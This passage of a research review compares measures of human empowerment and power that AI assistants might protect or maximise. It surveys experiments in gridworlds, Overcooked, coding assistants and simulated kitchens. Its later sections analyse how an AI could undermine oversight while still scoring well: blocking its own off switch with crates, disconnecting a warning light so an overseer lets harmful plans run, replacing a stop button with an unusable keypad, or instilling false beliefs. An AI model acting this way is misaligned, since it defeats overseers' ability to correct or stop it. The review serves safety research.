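If the person is not fully rational, her capability for s is the probability that she would actually produce it, which can be far below M(s). For example, the visitor without the code has an M of 1 for "open" but a real capability of 0.0001. The sum can then fall below empowerment, because empowerment still depends on the best available actions.

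For higher values of ζ, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result about a modified empowerment, which subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. The modified measure accounts for randomness in the world, but it still takes a maximum over everything the person could do, so it is no more sensitive to her mistakes than the original.

### When more options mean less power

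The contrast is starkest when an AI decides how many options to offer. Suppose it can give a person any number of options, k, each of which leads to a different outcome, and she wants one of those outcomes. In a Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to β times its value. The option she wants has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so she picks the right one with probability

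$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

The same holds for each of the k possible goals, so

$$I = \log_2\left(k\,C^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta\log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta\log_2\left(e^{\beta}+k-1\right)$$

A larger menu raises the first term, because there are more goals to attain, and lowers the last, because there are more ways to go wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, and therefore

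$$k^{*} = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options:

| Options | She gets what she wants | Individual power (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.4 | 10.0 |

With around 364 options, she has no more power than with one. Beyond that her score is negative, which is possible only because this example breaks Heitzig and Potham's rule that every state, including the present one, must belong to some goal. Following the rule would add a term of 1 to the sum and keep the score from going below zero, but it wouldn't change which menu is best.

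With β = 3, the right option is about 20 times as likely to be chosen as any given wrong one. The simple model of chess blunders has the same form, and its odds are about 15 for amateurs and 100 for tournament players. At those odds, the best menus have 14 and 99 options. A β of 3 is therefore not absurd, although chess moves are a poor guide to how people use menus. (This β is unrelated to the "blunder potential" in the chess study.)

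A designer should be cautious about this result because the person gets what she wants only 53% of the time on the best menu. With ζ = 2, the figure is always close to half, however skilled she is, and few people would call an assistant well designed if its users picked the wrong thing nearly half the time. The size of the best menu also depends heavily on ζ, and Heitzig and Potham chose the value 2 for its symmetry. Raising ζ to 5 cuts the menu to 5 options and lifts her success rate to 83%.

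The model also treats every wrong option as equally tempting, so each addition to the menu does the same harm. But real lists have structure, which is why people can find one word among 100,000 in an alphabetical dictionary. Arrangement matters even within the model. If the AI splits the 1,000 options into three successive menus of ten, the person's individual power rises from −1.4 to 2.4 bits when she allows for her own later mistakes in valuing each branch, and to 6.8 bits when she values the right branch at 1 each time. Her empowerment over the final outcome is 10 bits under every arrangement. So the calculation is better evidence for organising options well than for any particular limit on their number.

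### Why the AI would ask for confirmation

Slips also give the AI a reason to double-check. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order with probability ε. The AI can commit to waiting until it has received the same order k times in a row before it acts. If the orders disagree, the process starts again.

Each round has three possible results. All k orders are right with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the AI does what the person wants. All are wrong with probability εᵏ, and it does the opposite. Otherwise, with the remaining probability $q_k$, there is another round. Since every order takes one time step, her capability for either goal is

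$$C = \frac{\gamma^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{k}}{1-\gamma^{k}q_k}$$

For an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

| Matching orders required | AI ends up doing the right thing | Average time steps | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The AI would therefore ask for one confirmation. A second would raise reliability by only about one percentage point, which isn't worth the extra wait. The 2025 version arrived at two confirmations because it didn't discount the final, successful round, so the exact number shouldn't be taken too seriously.

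As the error rate increases, the best number of orders rises and then falls. With the same discount factor, one order is best at an error rate of 1%, two at 10%, three at 20% and one again at 50%. A person who makes that many mistakes often fails to confirm a correct order, and the AI learns nothing from her confirmations. The example also assumes that the AI takes only her present power into account. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham note that an AI that also took her later power into account would ask her to confirm more often, because she keeps the choice while the AI waits.

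According to Heitzig and Potham, an AI that maximised empowerment would not take human mistakes into account and would have no reason to ask. That is true if the model treats the slips as part of the person's behaviour. If the modeller puts them into the transition probabilities instead, the channel from the person's intention to the AI's action becomes noisy. Ignoring the delay, empowerment is then 0.53 bits with one order and 0.90 bits with two, so an AI that maximised it would also ask. When slips are random, careful modelling can therefore give empowerment some of the benefits of the new measure.

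Confirmation works in both versions because the errors are independent. But if the person has misunderstood what A does, her errors are not independent, and she will order A and then confirm it each time she is asked.

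## Do assistants built to empower people assume an ideal chooser?

Measures that allow for human limits are mainly theoretical so far. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and testing of their approach to a companion paper. The assistants that researchers have trained and tried out on people instead use empowerment, which by definition assumes an ideal chooser.

In practice these assistants seldom compute empowerment exactly. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and nobody can list those for a half-written program. So designers usually replace the maximum over action probabilities with a particular behaviour. Whether the score still overstates what a person can do depends on whose behaviour they choose.

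### Random actions

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say they were the first to use empowerment successfully in an assistant for real people. They define empowerment in the standard way but estimate it from random behaviour.

Their first test was a gridworld in which heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. Du and colleagues compared an empowerment assistant with assistants that tried to infer the person's goal. The empowerment assistant estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. When blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid, goal inference worked every time with only two candidate goals, including the real one. The person reached the goal only 55% of the time if it was missing from the list, and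 50% if every cell was a candidate. Goal inference typically failed because the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for goal inference at its best.

With a large enough sample, counting end states again assumes an ideal chooser. The count ignores how often each end state comes up, so in a deterministic world it approaches the number of reachable states, which is what exact empowerment counts. In the safe example, 1,000 random codes include the right one about 10% of the time, and 100,000 almost always do. The visitor's score would therefore depend on how much computation the assistant can run, regardless of what she knows about the code.

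Du and colleagues needed a faster method for their test with people, who played the game Lunar Lander. The player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but wasn't given the flags' location. From each state, the copilot simulated ten runs of random actions, and it received a small bonus for states where the final positions varied widely.

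Variance is a rough substitute for capacity. Two equally likely end points ten metres apart have a variance of 25, while nine in a row, one metre apart, have a variance of only 6.7, even though the nine give a capacity of 3.17 bits and the two give only 1. Variance also doesn't distinguish control from chance. The faulty mechanism that sends the visitor to a random room whatever she does would produce a high variance, although her empowerment is zero. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

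The bonus still helped players land. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, and landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it. They reported that the copilot with the bonus made the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, but that difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Du and colleagues had to keep the bonus small, because a copilot that weighted it too heavily overrode the player and hovered to keep every landing site available instead of landing.

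Neither copilot used exact empowerment, so the study can't show whether an ideal chooser would have been a better or worse guide than a random one. The study also included no copilot with a simple reward for stable flight, which is what most players seem to have found useful.

When a plan is long, a measure that assumes a random chooser underrates capable people, while one that assumes an ideal chooser overrates them. If a door is twenty steps to the right and each step goes left or right by chance, only about one run in a million reaches the door in twenty steps, though anyone who can see the door can walk to it. Both measures give the same score to everyone in the same position.

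### What the person usually does

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the person's own behaviour. They call their measure effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between the person's action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant currently behave, added up over time:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, I(A_t; S^{+} \mid s_t)\right]$$

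Here A is the person's action and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The formula has no maximum.

To estimate it, Myers and colleagues train neural networks on a matching task. Given a moment in a recorded interaction and a set of later states, the networks learn to pick out the later state that really followed. One network sees the person's action and another doesn't. The difference between their scores estimates

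$$\log\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s, a)}{P(s^{+}\mid s)}$$

The assistant's reward measures, up to a constant, how much more likely a later state became because of what the person did. The assistant needs to observe the person's actions, but it doesn't need a list of her goals or of everything she could have done.

An ideal chooser is absent from the estimate, but a fairly well-informed one appears in the accompanying theorem. If J is the average reward the person achieves over many random goals, then for a long enough horizon

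$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\,\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states, and that she is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β. For a given amount of effective empowerment, the guaranteed reward is lower for a more reliable person. The guaranteed reward is only a lower bound, so raising effective empowerment may leave the actual reward unchanged.

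A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes, but her choices still depend on the true value of each action, including how the assistant will respond. The theorem therefore does not really cover people who don't know what their actions are worth. At the safe, with β = 3, a Boltzmann-rational visitor would type the right code in 0.2% of attempts, while the real visitor, who doesn't know the code, would do so in 0.01%.

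Myers and colleagues tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen and have to prepare dishes together. The human player was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. Scores in three kitchens were as follows:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
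| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment matched or beat the other methods in every test, but those methods were weak baselines. An assistant that pressed buttons at random did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the third. Effective empowerment scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In the gridworld with blocks, it matched AvE with two blocks and clearly beat it with more. None of these tests involved real people.

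### What changes when the maximum goes

The table below applies three of these estimates to the safe, for visitors who differ in what they know and want.

| | Knows the code, wants it open half the time | Has no idea, wants it open half the time | Knows the code, never wants it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End states found in 1,000 random tries (bits, on average) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
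| Effective empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.0008 | 0 |

Only effective empowerment distinguishes the visitor who knows the code from the one who doesn't. But it also gives zero to the visitor in the last column, who could open the safe at any time but doesn't want to. The striker in front of an open goal presents the same problem. An assistant trained on the behaviour of people with settled habits has little reason to protect the options they rarely use.

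Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, measured how far the two versions disagree. They generated 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, and simulated people who wanted one of the outcomes and always took the best action for it. On average, these people's actions carried 85% of the information that the channel capacity allows. When the researchers used each measure to pick the best of 50 situations, the two picks matched only 58% of the time. The simulated people were fully rational, so this disagreement comes entirely from the difference between the information a channel could carry and the information that goal-seeking behaviour sends through it, and human error would add to it.

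In one of their constructed cases, dropping the maximum clearly helps. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. A robot can either let her work towards her goals or block them and give her a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices, or 3 bits, and so 9 bits over three steps. If the robot helps instead, there are only 13 distinguishable outcomes, because she can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none. That gives log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the useless switches. But a person who is pursuing her goal never touches them, so her actual behaviour carries no information if she has the switchboard and 2 bits if the robot helps. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would therefore help her.

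Another of their results counts against both empowerment and effective empowerment. Mutual information depends on whether different actions lead to different results, regardless of whether the person wanted those results. Suppose a lift has two buttons, and someone swaps the wires. A visitor who wants the café presses the café button and arrives at the library, and one who wants the library arrives at the café. Each button still leads reliably to one floor, so both measures stay at 1 bit, although nobody gets where they meant to go. Most people would notice after one ride and start pressing the other button, but the score would still be 1 bit. An estimator can therefore avoid the ideal chooser completely and still fail to distinguish a person who succeeds from one who is consistently wrong. Individual power does distinguish them, because it counts attained goals.

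### Predicting what a programmer would type

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from games to programming. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well but then includes a decision the programmer disagrees with. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a real decision to make.

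Their method, called Empower, starts from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the continuation is, given only the code so far. The training example is the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and η is a threshold. At η = 0.32, the value in the simulations, the continuation needs a probability of at least 80%. At η = 4, which people in a pilot study preferred, it needs only about 6%.

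The method is connected to empowerment by an inequality. The mutual information between the programmer's next piece of text and the future program can't exceed the entropy of that text. So if the text is easy to predict, the programmer has little influence by typing it, and the assistant may as well type it for her. But text that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her influence that matters to her. A variable's name may be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, even though it doesn't affect what the program does. The method also assumes that the next unpredictable point is a good place to give her back control, without calculating how much power she would then have.

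This calculation does not assume an ideal chooser. The language model predicts ordinary code, so it gives a low probability to an ingenious solution that few programmers would think of. For the main simulations, however, the programs it was trained on were written by another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, rather than by people. Gemma wrote them as attempted solutions to 4,138 competition problems, and then also played the human programmer.

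With an Empower assistant, this simulated programmer solved 17% to 18% of 554 new problems, compared with 6% to 10% with the other assistants in the results table. These included assistants trained to suggest a fixed number of tokens (short chunks of text), so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. With a different model as the programmer, the lead was large for two of the three assistants and within the margin of error for the third. The results include no comparison with the simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helps.

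Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who spent 15 minutes on a programming problem with each of two assistants. Fourteen preferred Empower to an untrained model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. They accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. But Empower's suggestions were about half as long and there were fewer of them, 208 per person against 333, so people accepted an average of about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other model. The participants may have liked Empower because it left decisions to them or because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an assistant that made equally few and equally short suggestions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

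Preference is an unreliable sign of power. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with distorted beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions they wouldn't endorse. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. The study's notion of power is broader than control over a program, but its finding is a good reason not to treat the votes of 14 programmers as a measurement of empowerment.

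### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant affects a person it isn't trying to help. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids full of boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps, then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

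The empowerment assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%, with the highest figure for those that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant calculated the user's future assuming the bystander would move at random, so it already accounted for the interference and had less reason to stop it. Training an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had lowered it, but the user then reached fewer goals.

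In these grids, the user and the bystander find their routes with A*, a standard algorithm for shortest paths. Removing the maximum from the formula doesn't guarantee realistic people, because the simulated people may still choose expertly. If real people are slower to find a way round the boxes, the same assistant could affect them by more than these percentages.

### Planning around a partner who is too good

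Other experiments test what happens when an AI expects a highly competent partner and gets a weaker one. They don't test the power measures, because none of their agents computes empowerment, POWER or attainable utility.

Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the *Overcooked* environment for this purpose. Agents trained with copies of themselves or with other agents in training played very well together. But when paired with a model that imitates human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to their partner's actions. The same pattern appeared with real people, though it was weaker.

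Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning algorithm, which benefited from a human model only when it had the exact model of the partner it was playing with. Measures such as individual power and suboptimal POWER also require a human model, so replacing an ideal chooser with a realistic one may bring little benefit if the realistic one is slightly wrong.

A partner may depart from the best strategy out of preference rather than incompetence. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The AI had trained with partners who had different styles but all played to maximise the score. It ignored the player's trips to fetch tomatoes and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups that nobody had ordered. To fix this, the paper proposes training the AI with partners who have varied preferences,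 including some that lower the score.

Hamade and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In one variant, a strong engine and a much weaker one play on the same side, and which of them makes each move is random. Conventional engines made poor partners because they choose moves without considering that someone else may have to follow them up. Engines designed to allow for the weaker partner won more in a team, although they were worse at ordinary chess. The advice that Narayanan and colleagues gave to human players relies on the same principle.

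These results make it plausible that an assistant would also serve people badly if it overestimated what they could do with the options it gave them. In *Overcooked*, a wrong assumption about the partner ruins a soup within seconds and lowers the score the AI is trained on. But if an assistant overestimates a person's power, the error may have no visible effect until she needs an option and can't find it. By then the assistant may have been rewarded for years.

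### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies has compared an assistant that maximises exact empowerment with one that uses a realistic human model, giving each to a separate group of people. The versions of AvE and its successors that people used had already dropped the ideal chooser, so their successes are not evidence that the assumption is harmless or that it does harm.

The tasks would also have hidden most of the problem. In a small grid, the options are neighbouring cells, and anyone can see how to reach them, so an ideal chooser and an ordinary person differ little. Yang and colleagues also looked only three steps ahead, and the derivation in Ellis and colleagues covers just one piece of text at a time. People in the two user studies spent minutes with each assistant, and neither study measured what they could do without it afterwards. A programmer who lets an assistant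 write all the routine code might get more done this month but be less able to work without it next year.

The gap is largest for options that people haven't discovered. Random runs rarely find a long route, recordings of past behaviour contain only what people already do, and a language model trained on ordinary code gives unusual ideas a low probability. If the building has an emergency exit that nobody has noticed, exact empowerment counts it in full, but an estimate from recorded behaviour gives it no weight. An assistant that learned by trial and error might discover that pointing out the exit changes people's behaviour, but only after trying it, and none of these experiments included anything to point out.

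A small experiment could test this directly. It would need a task with few enough states to calculate empowerment exactly, and with at least one valuable option that most people miss. One assistant would maximise exact empowerment, another effective empowerment, and a third individual power, using a human model fitted to other participants. The researchers would then assign each participant a goal that the assistant didn't know, switch the assistant off, and record how many people reached their goal.

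## When does the assumption make an AI less safe?

A measure that assumes an ideal chooser gives an upper bound on what anyone actually achieves. Whether it is safe to rely on that bound depends on whose power it describes.

In the example of the safe with 10,000 codes, everyone has a POWER of 2/3, but a person who doesn't know the code actually gets just over 1/2. If a safety rule forbids an AI to have a POWER above 0.6, an AI that doesn't know the code breaks the rule when it is in front of the safe, although it could do almost nothing there. Its designers move it away unnecessarily, which makes it slightly less useful. If a rule instead requires people to have a POWER of at least 0.6, a person who doesn't know the code already meets the requirement, so nobody gives her the code and she still can't open the safe.

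Assuming an ideal chooser overstates how much power an agent has. This errs towards caution when the measure is used to limit an AI's power, because the AI will stay under any limit that an ideal chooser in its position would stay under. The overstatement is dangerous when the measure is used to check that people have enough power, since a person may fall short of a minimum that an ideal chooser in their position would exceed.

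The danger is greater if an AI maximises people's score than if it only keeps the score above a minimum. An AI that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is unusually overstated, as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

### Options that nobody can use

Suppose an AI runs a production line, and its designers require that the operator's empowerment over the line never fall below 1 bit, which is enough to choose whether the line runs or stops. A red stop button meets this requirement, but so does a keypad on which a single twelve-digit code stops the line, even if nobody knows the code. Trying every code at ten seconds each would take more than 300,000 years. If operators sometimes stop the line and reduce output, the AI does better at its task with the keypad, and the requirement gives it no reason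 to keep the button.

An AI that maximised the operator's empowerment might keep the button and add 1,000 settings, each behind its own secret code. Her empowerment would rise from 1 bit to almost 10, and her POWER under uniform random rewards would rise from 2/3 to 0.999, but without the codes she could do no more than before.

Both cases follow from the definitions, but none of the experiments with assistants tested for them. Heitzig and Potham describe a related case, in which a robot that does research and shares its findings with a person may gain more power than she does, because only the robot understands some of them. They say this is a possible side effect of maximising their own measure, individual power, but may not be a problem if people gain power too. Individual power at least doesn't count findings she can't use. Empowerment would count everything she could do by acting on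 them, so it would understate the gap between her and the robot.

Designers can count a control only after an operator has used it successfully. This test is easy and worth doing for an off switch, but it is much harder for the many small options that an assistant creates or rearranges every day. Designers can also make the calculation treat the code as unknown to the operator, which brings the keypad's score close to zero. This works only because it drops the assumption that the chooser knows her environment.

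### Knowledge that the score leaves out

An AI can also leave every control in place but take away people's knowledge of how to use them. Suppose a control room has twenty identical switches, one of which stops the pumps, and a robot repainting the room can save an hour by painting over the labels. If it does, an operator who has time to try only one switch will stop the pumps one time in twenty instead of every time, and her individual power over the pumps (with ζ = 2) will fall from 1 bit to 0.004. Her empowerment will still be 1 bit, and her attainable utility for stopping the pumps won't change, so a robot that protected only those two scores would paint over the labels. It could also throw away the manual or cancel the training course, because both scores assume an ideal chooser, who needs neither.

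*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) calls this kind of harm an epistemic side effect. An AI causes one when it changes what others know or believe in a way that its objective didn't specify, for example by changing a password. The paper counts a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a person can lose knowledge while her beliefs stay the same. If a robot moves the plates, she still believes they are in the old cupboard. Subjective empowerment depends only on her beliefs, so it would also miss this loss.

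Klassen and colleagues tested three robots in a small simulated kitchen. Each robot cooks a meal and leaves, then a simulated person comes in to fetch something. She can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't seen what the robot did. The first robot considers only its own task. The second also gets a reward for how well the person will do afterwards, but assumes that she sees everything, which makes her close to an ideal chooser. The third gets the same kind of reward but allows for what she has and hasn't seen. The table shows how each robot's behaviour affected the person.

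| Situation | Robot ignores her | Robot assumes she sees everything | Robot allows for what she has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the plates | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She wants the plates and checks only one cupboard | She never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the wet-floor test, the robot's shortest route runs over the warning sign. A robot that assumes the human can see the water knocks the sign over, and she slips. A robot that allows for her limited view goes around the sign and takes a penalty of 2. In the last test, a robot that leaves the cupboard open lets her find food that she doesn't know is expired, and she eats it, whereas an ideal chooser would have left it alone.

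The robot that assumed perfect sight did well in the first three tests partly by luck. It put everything into the right-hand cupboard, where the plates already were. If the person who checks only one cupboard had wanted the utensils, she would never have found them.

The last robot protected her in the third test even though its model of her was wrong. The model predicted that she would try the other cupboard if the first was empty, but the robot had put everything back, so she didn't need to. This is encouraging, because restoring things to where people expect them helps people with many different habits. But the kitchen is small, and the researchers wrote the possible human behaviours by hand.

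The change to the mathematics is small. When the robot finishes, its last reward becomes

$$r' = \alpha_1 r + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(h,s)\right]$$

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, the two α's weight its own task and the person's prospects, s is the real state of the kitchen, and h is everything the person has observed. Her choice of action depends on h, and the result of that action depends on s. The optimal value in POWER depends only on s, so it can't change when a robot alters what she has seen.

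Even so, this reward discourages false beliefs only if they make the person do worse. Klassen and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly penalise creating them. Heitzig and Potham expect a similar weakness in their own approach. An AI that maximised their measure might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalising differences between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts. So when a measure doesn't assume an ideal chooser, an AI has a reason to influence what people believe, but not always to tell them the truth.

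Even if a model is detailed enough to include labels and manuals as physical objects, the standard measures would treat their destruction much like the burning of a novel, because an ideal chooser needs a manual no more than a novel. Adding the person's memory to the state doesn't fix this. The optimal policy picks the right switch whatever she remembers, unless the modeller requires her actions to depend on her memory.

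A better reply is that people can usually relearn what they have lost, but somebody must still know enough to teach them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that critical human review of AI agents could become obsolete, a risk it calls diminished epistemic oversight. If reviewers kept the authority to reject an AI's work but lost the skill to judge it, their empowerment would stay the same.

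### The AI's ability in place of people's

Heitzig and Potham and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) point out that AUP protects only the AI's own options. The AI may therefore treat a loss as harmless because the AI could work around it, even though people could not.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, show this happening in simulated kitchens that agents use one after another. They compared an agent that protects its own future abilities with a "considerate" agent that protects the next agent's. The first uses a method by Krakovna and colleagues that, like AUP, considers only the agent's own abilities. When both kitchen users had the same abilities, both methods worked, and the agent closed the fridge so that the next one could still make a salad.

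The results differed when the next agent had an allergy. After cooking, an agent without allergies needs only one step to make the kitchen usable again, while an allergic agent needs a two-step disinfection. The agent that protected its own abilities took the single step, so the allergic agent couldn't cook at all. In another test, a tall agent put the salt on the top shelf, and its shorter successor needed an extra step. The considerate agent avoided both problems.

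AUP would not prevent the problem with the salt. If a tall robot can reach both shelves equally easily, its Q-values are the same wherever it puts the salt, so AUP does not penalise it for choosing the top shelf. The problem is more serious if a robot stacks heavy crates in front of its own off switch, and it can move them in a minute but nobody else can. If the robot's model predicts that people would otherwise have switched it off, the crates make it better able to pursue its goals, and AUP penalises it. But if nobody used the switch during training, the model may predict no shutdown, and the penalty may be close to zero.

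An agent that considers other people's abilities can still assume that they are ideal choosers. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' tests, six agents share a doll, and the considerate agent assumes that each of the others acts optimally. The agent also has to give other people enough weight. In a test with a shared key, when the considerate agent gave the interests of five others a weight of 1, it left the key where two of them could reach it. It took a weight of 5 for four of them to be able to reach it, and 25 for all five.

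The best defence of AUP is that people will be able to use the AI's abilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* describes a game in which the AI acts before it knows the real objective, then learns it from a human and pursues it. In that game, the AI's ability is the right thing to protect, because a short person who wants the salt, for example, can ask the robot for it.

This defence works as long as the robot is around, it does what people ask, and somebody notices mistakes in time to correct them. It doesn't cover what people may need to do without the robot or in spite of it, such as moving the crates. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* allows any scoring function in place of the AI's Q-values, so designers could in principle use a score for what people can do. But they would still have to decide how capable to assume people are.

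### Correction needs a vigilant person

Carey and Everitt work out the conditions under which correcting an AI protects people. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking for as long as possible. It can influence whether a user asks it to stop, and can open a new window after she has asked. In their model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI responds.

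An AI is *obedient* if it always shuts down on request. A person is *vigilant* if she requests a shutdown whenever she would be better off on average with the AI off, given what she has observed:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{her information}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{off}} \mid \text{her information}] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{she requests a shutdown}$$

Here U is how well things turn out for her, and 0 is a neutral result. Finally, an AI is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave her with at least 0 on average. Caution stops the AI from making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient, cautious AI that ensures she is vigilant benefits her on average. They also connect the result to Turner's idea of non-obstruction, under which she does at least as well with the AI on as with it off. An obedient AI that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive for every change in her goals and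 behaviour that leaves her vigilant, and no other AI is.

To control an AI with an off switch, a person has to notice when to press it, and the AI has to obey. Empowerment falls if the AI ignores the switch, because pressing it no longer changes the outcome. But empowerment doesn't fall if the person stops paying attention, because the measure assumes an ideal chooser who is always vigilant.

Vigilance gives limited protection because it depends on the information the person has. Suppose 95% of an AI's plans are worth 1 to her, the other 5% are worth −10, and a stopped plan is worth 0. If a warning light identifies the harmful plans, she stops only those and gets 0.95 on average. If the AI disconnects the light, the average plan is still worth 0.45, which is better than stopping it, so she lets every plan run. The AI is still obedient and cautious, she is still vigilant, and her empowerment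 over whether the AI runs is still 1 bit. But the harmful plans now run, and her average result has fallen from 0.95 to 0.45.

If one plan in five were harmful, the average plan would leave her 1.2 worse off. Without the light, a vigilant person would have to stop every plan, including the good ones, while a person who was used to trusting the AI might let them all run. Carey and Everitt say that better information lets a vigilant person request fewer shutdowns, which in this example would let her keep the good plans.

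Ensuring vigilance is also hard in practice. To check whether an overseer is vigilant, an AI would need to know what is really good for her, and an AI that knew this could just do it. Carey and Everitt list methods that might come close, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of her, or tools that inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of lying. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because their theorem requires vigilance with certainty. They also suggest AUP for achieving caution. This seems a better use for it, since a preference for small and reversible effects doesn't depend on what the overseer knows.

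*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats access to the off switch and truthful communication as separate objectives, both ranked above the AI's task. An AI built this way couldn't justify a lie by how much it helped with the task. But the person also needs information in a form she can use, and a truthful 900-page report might not make her vigilant.

### Useless switches for a perfect person

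Some failures of empowerment are not caused by human limits. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, the board of useless switches scores 9 bits of empowerment and real help scores only 3.70. The person already pursues her four goals perfectly, so a better model of her would not fix the problem, which is that empowerment ignores goals. Alamdari and colleagues had warned in 2022 that features nobody wants to control could distort the measure.

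The difference can be arbitrarily large. With m switches and T steps, the board gives T log₂(m + 1) bits, while help with N goals gives log₂(NT + 1). With 31 switches, four goals and ten steps, the scores are 50 bits and 5.4 bits. The person can't make good use of the extra capacity by signalling with the switches either, because telling the robot which of the four goals she has takes only 2 bits.

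To show how empowerment relates to getting what one wants, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce *goal revelation*, the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens. It measures how much an onlooker who doesn't know her goal would learn about it by watching events unfold. They then prove a chain of bounds:

$$B \;\le\; \underbrace{I(G;\xi)}_{\text{goal revelation}} \;\le\; \underbrace{I(A\to\xi)}_{\text{information from her actions}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{empowerment}}$$

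G is her goal, A is her actions and ξ is the sequence of states that follows. The arrow means the quantity counts only information that flows from her actions to later states. This matters because she can react to what happens along the way.

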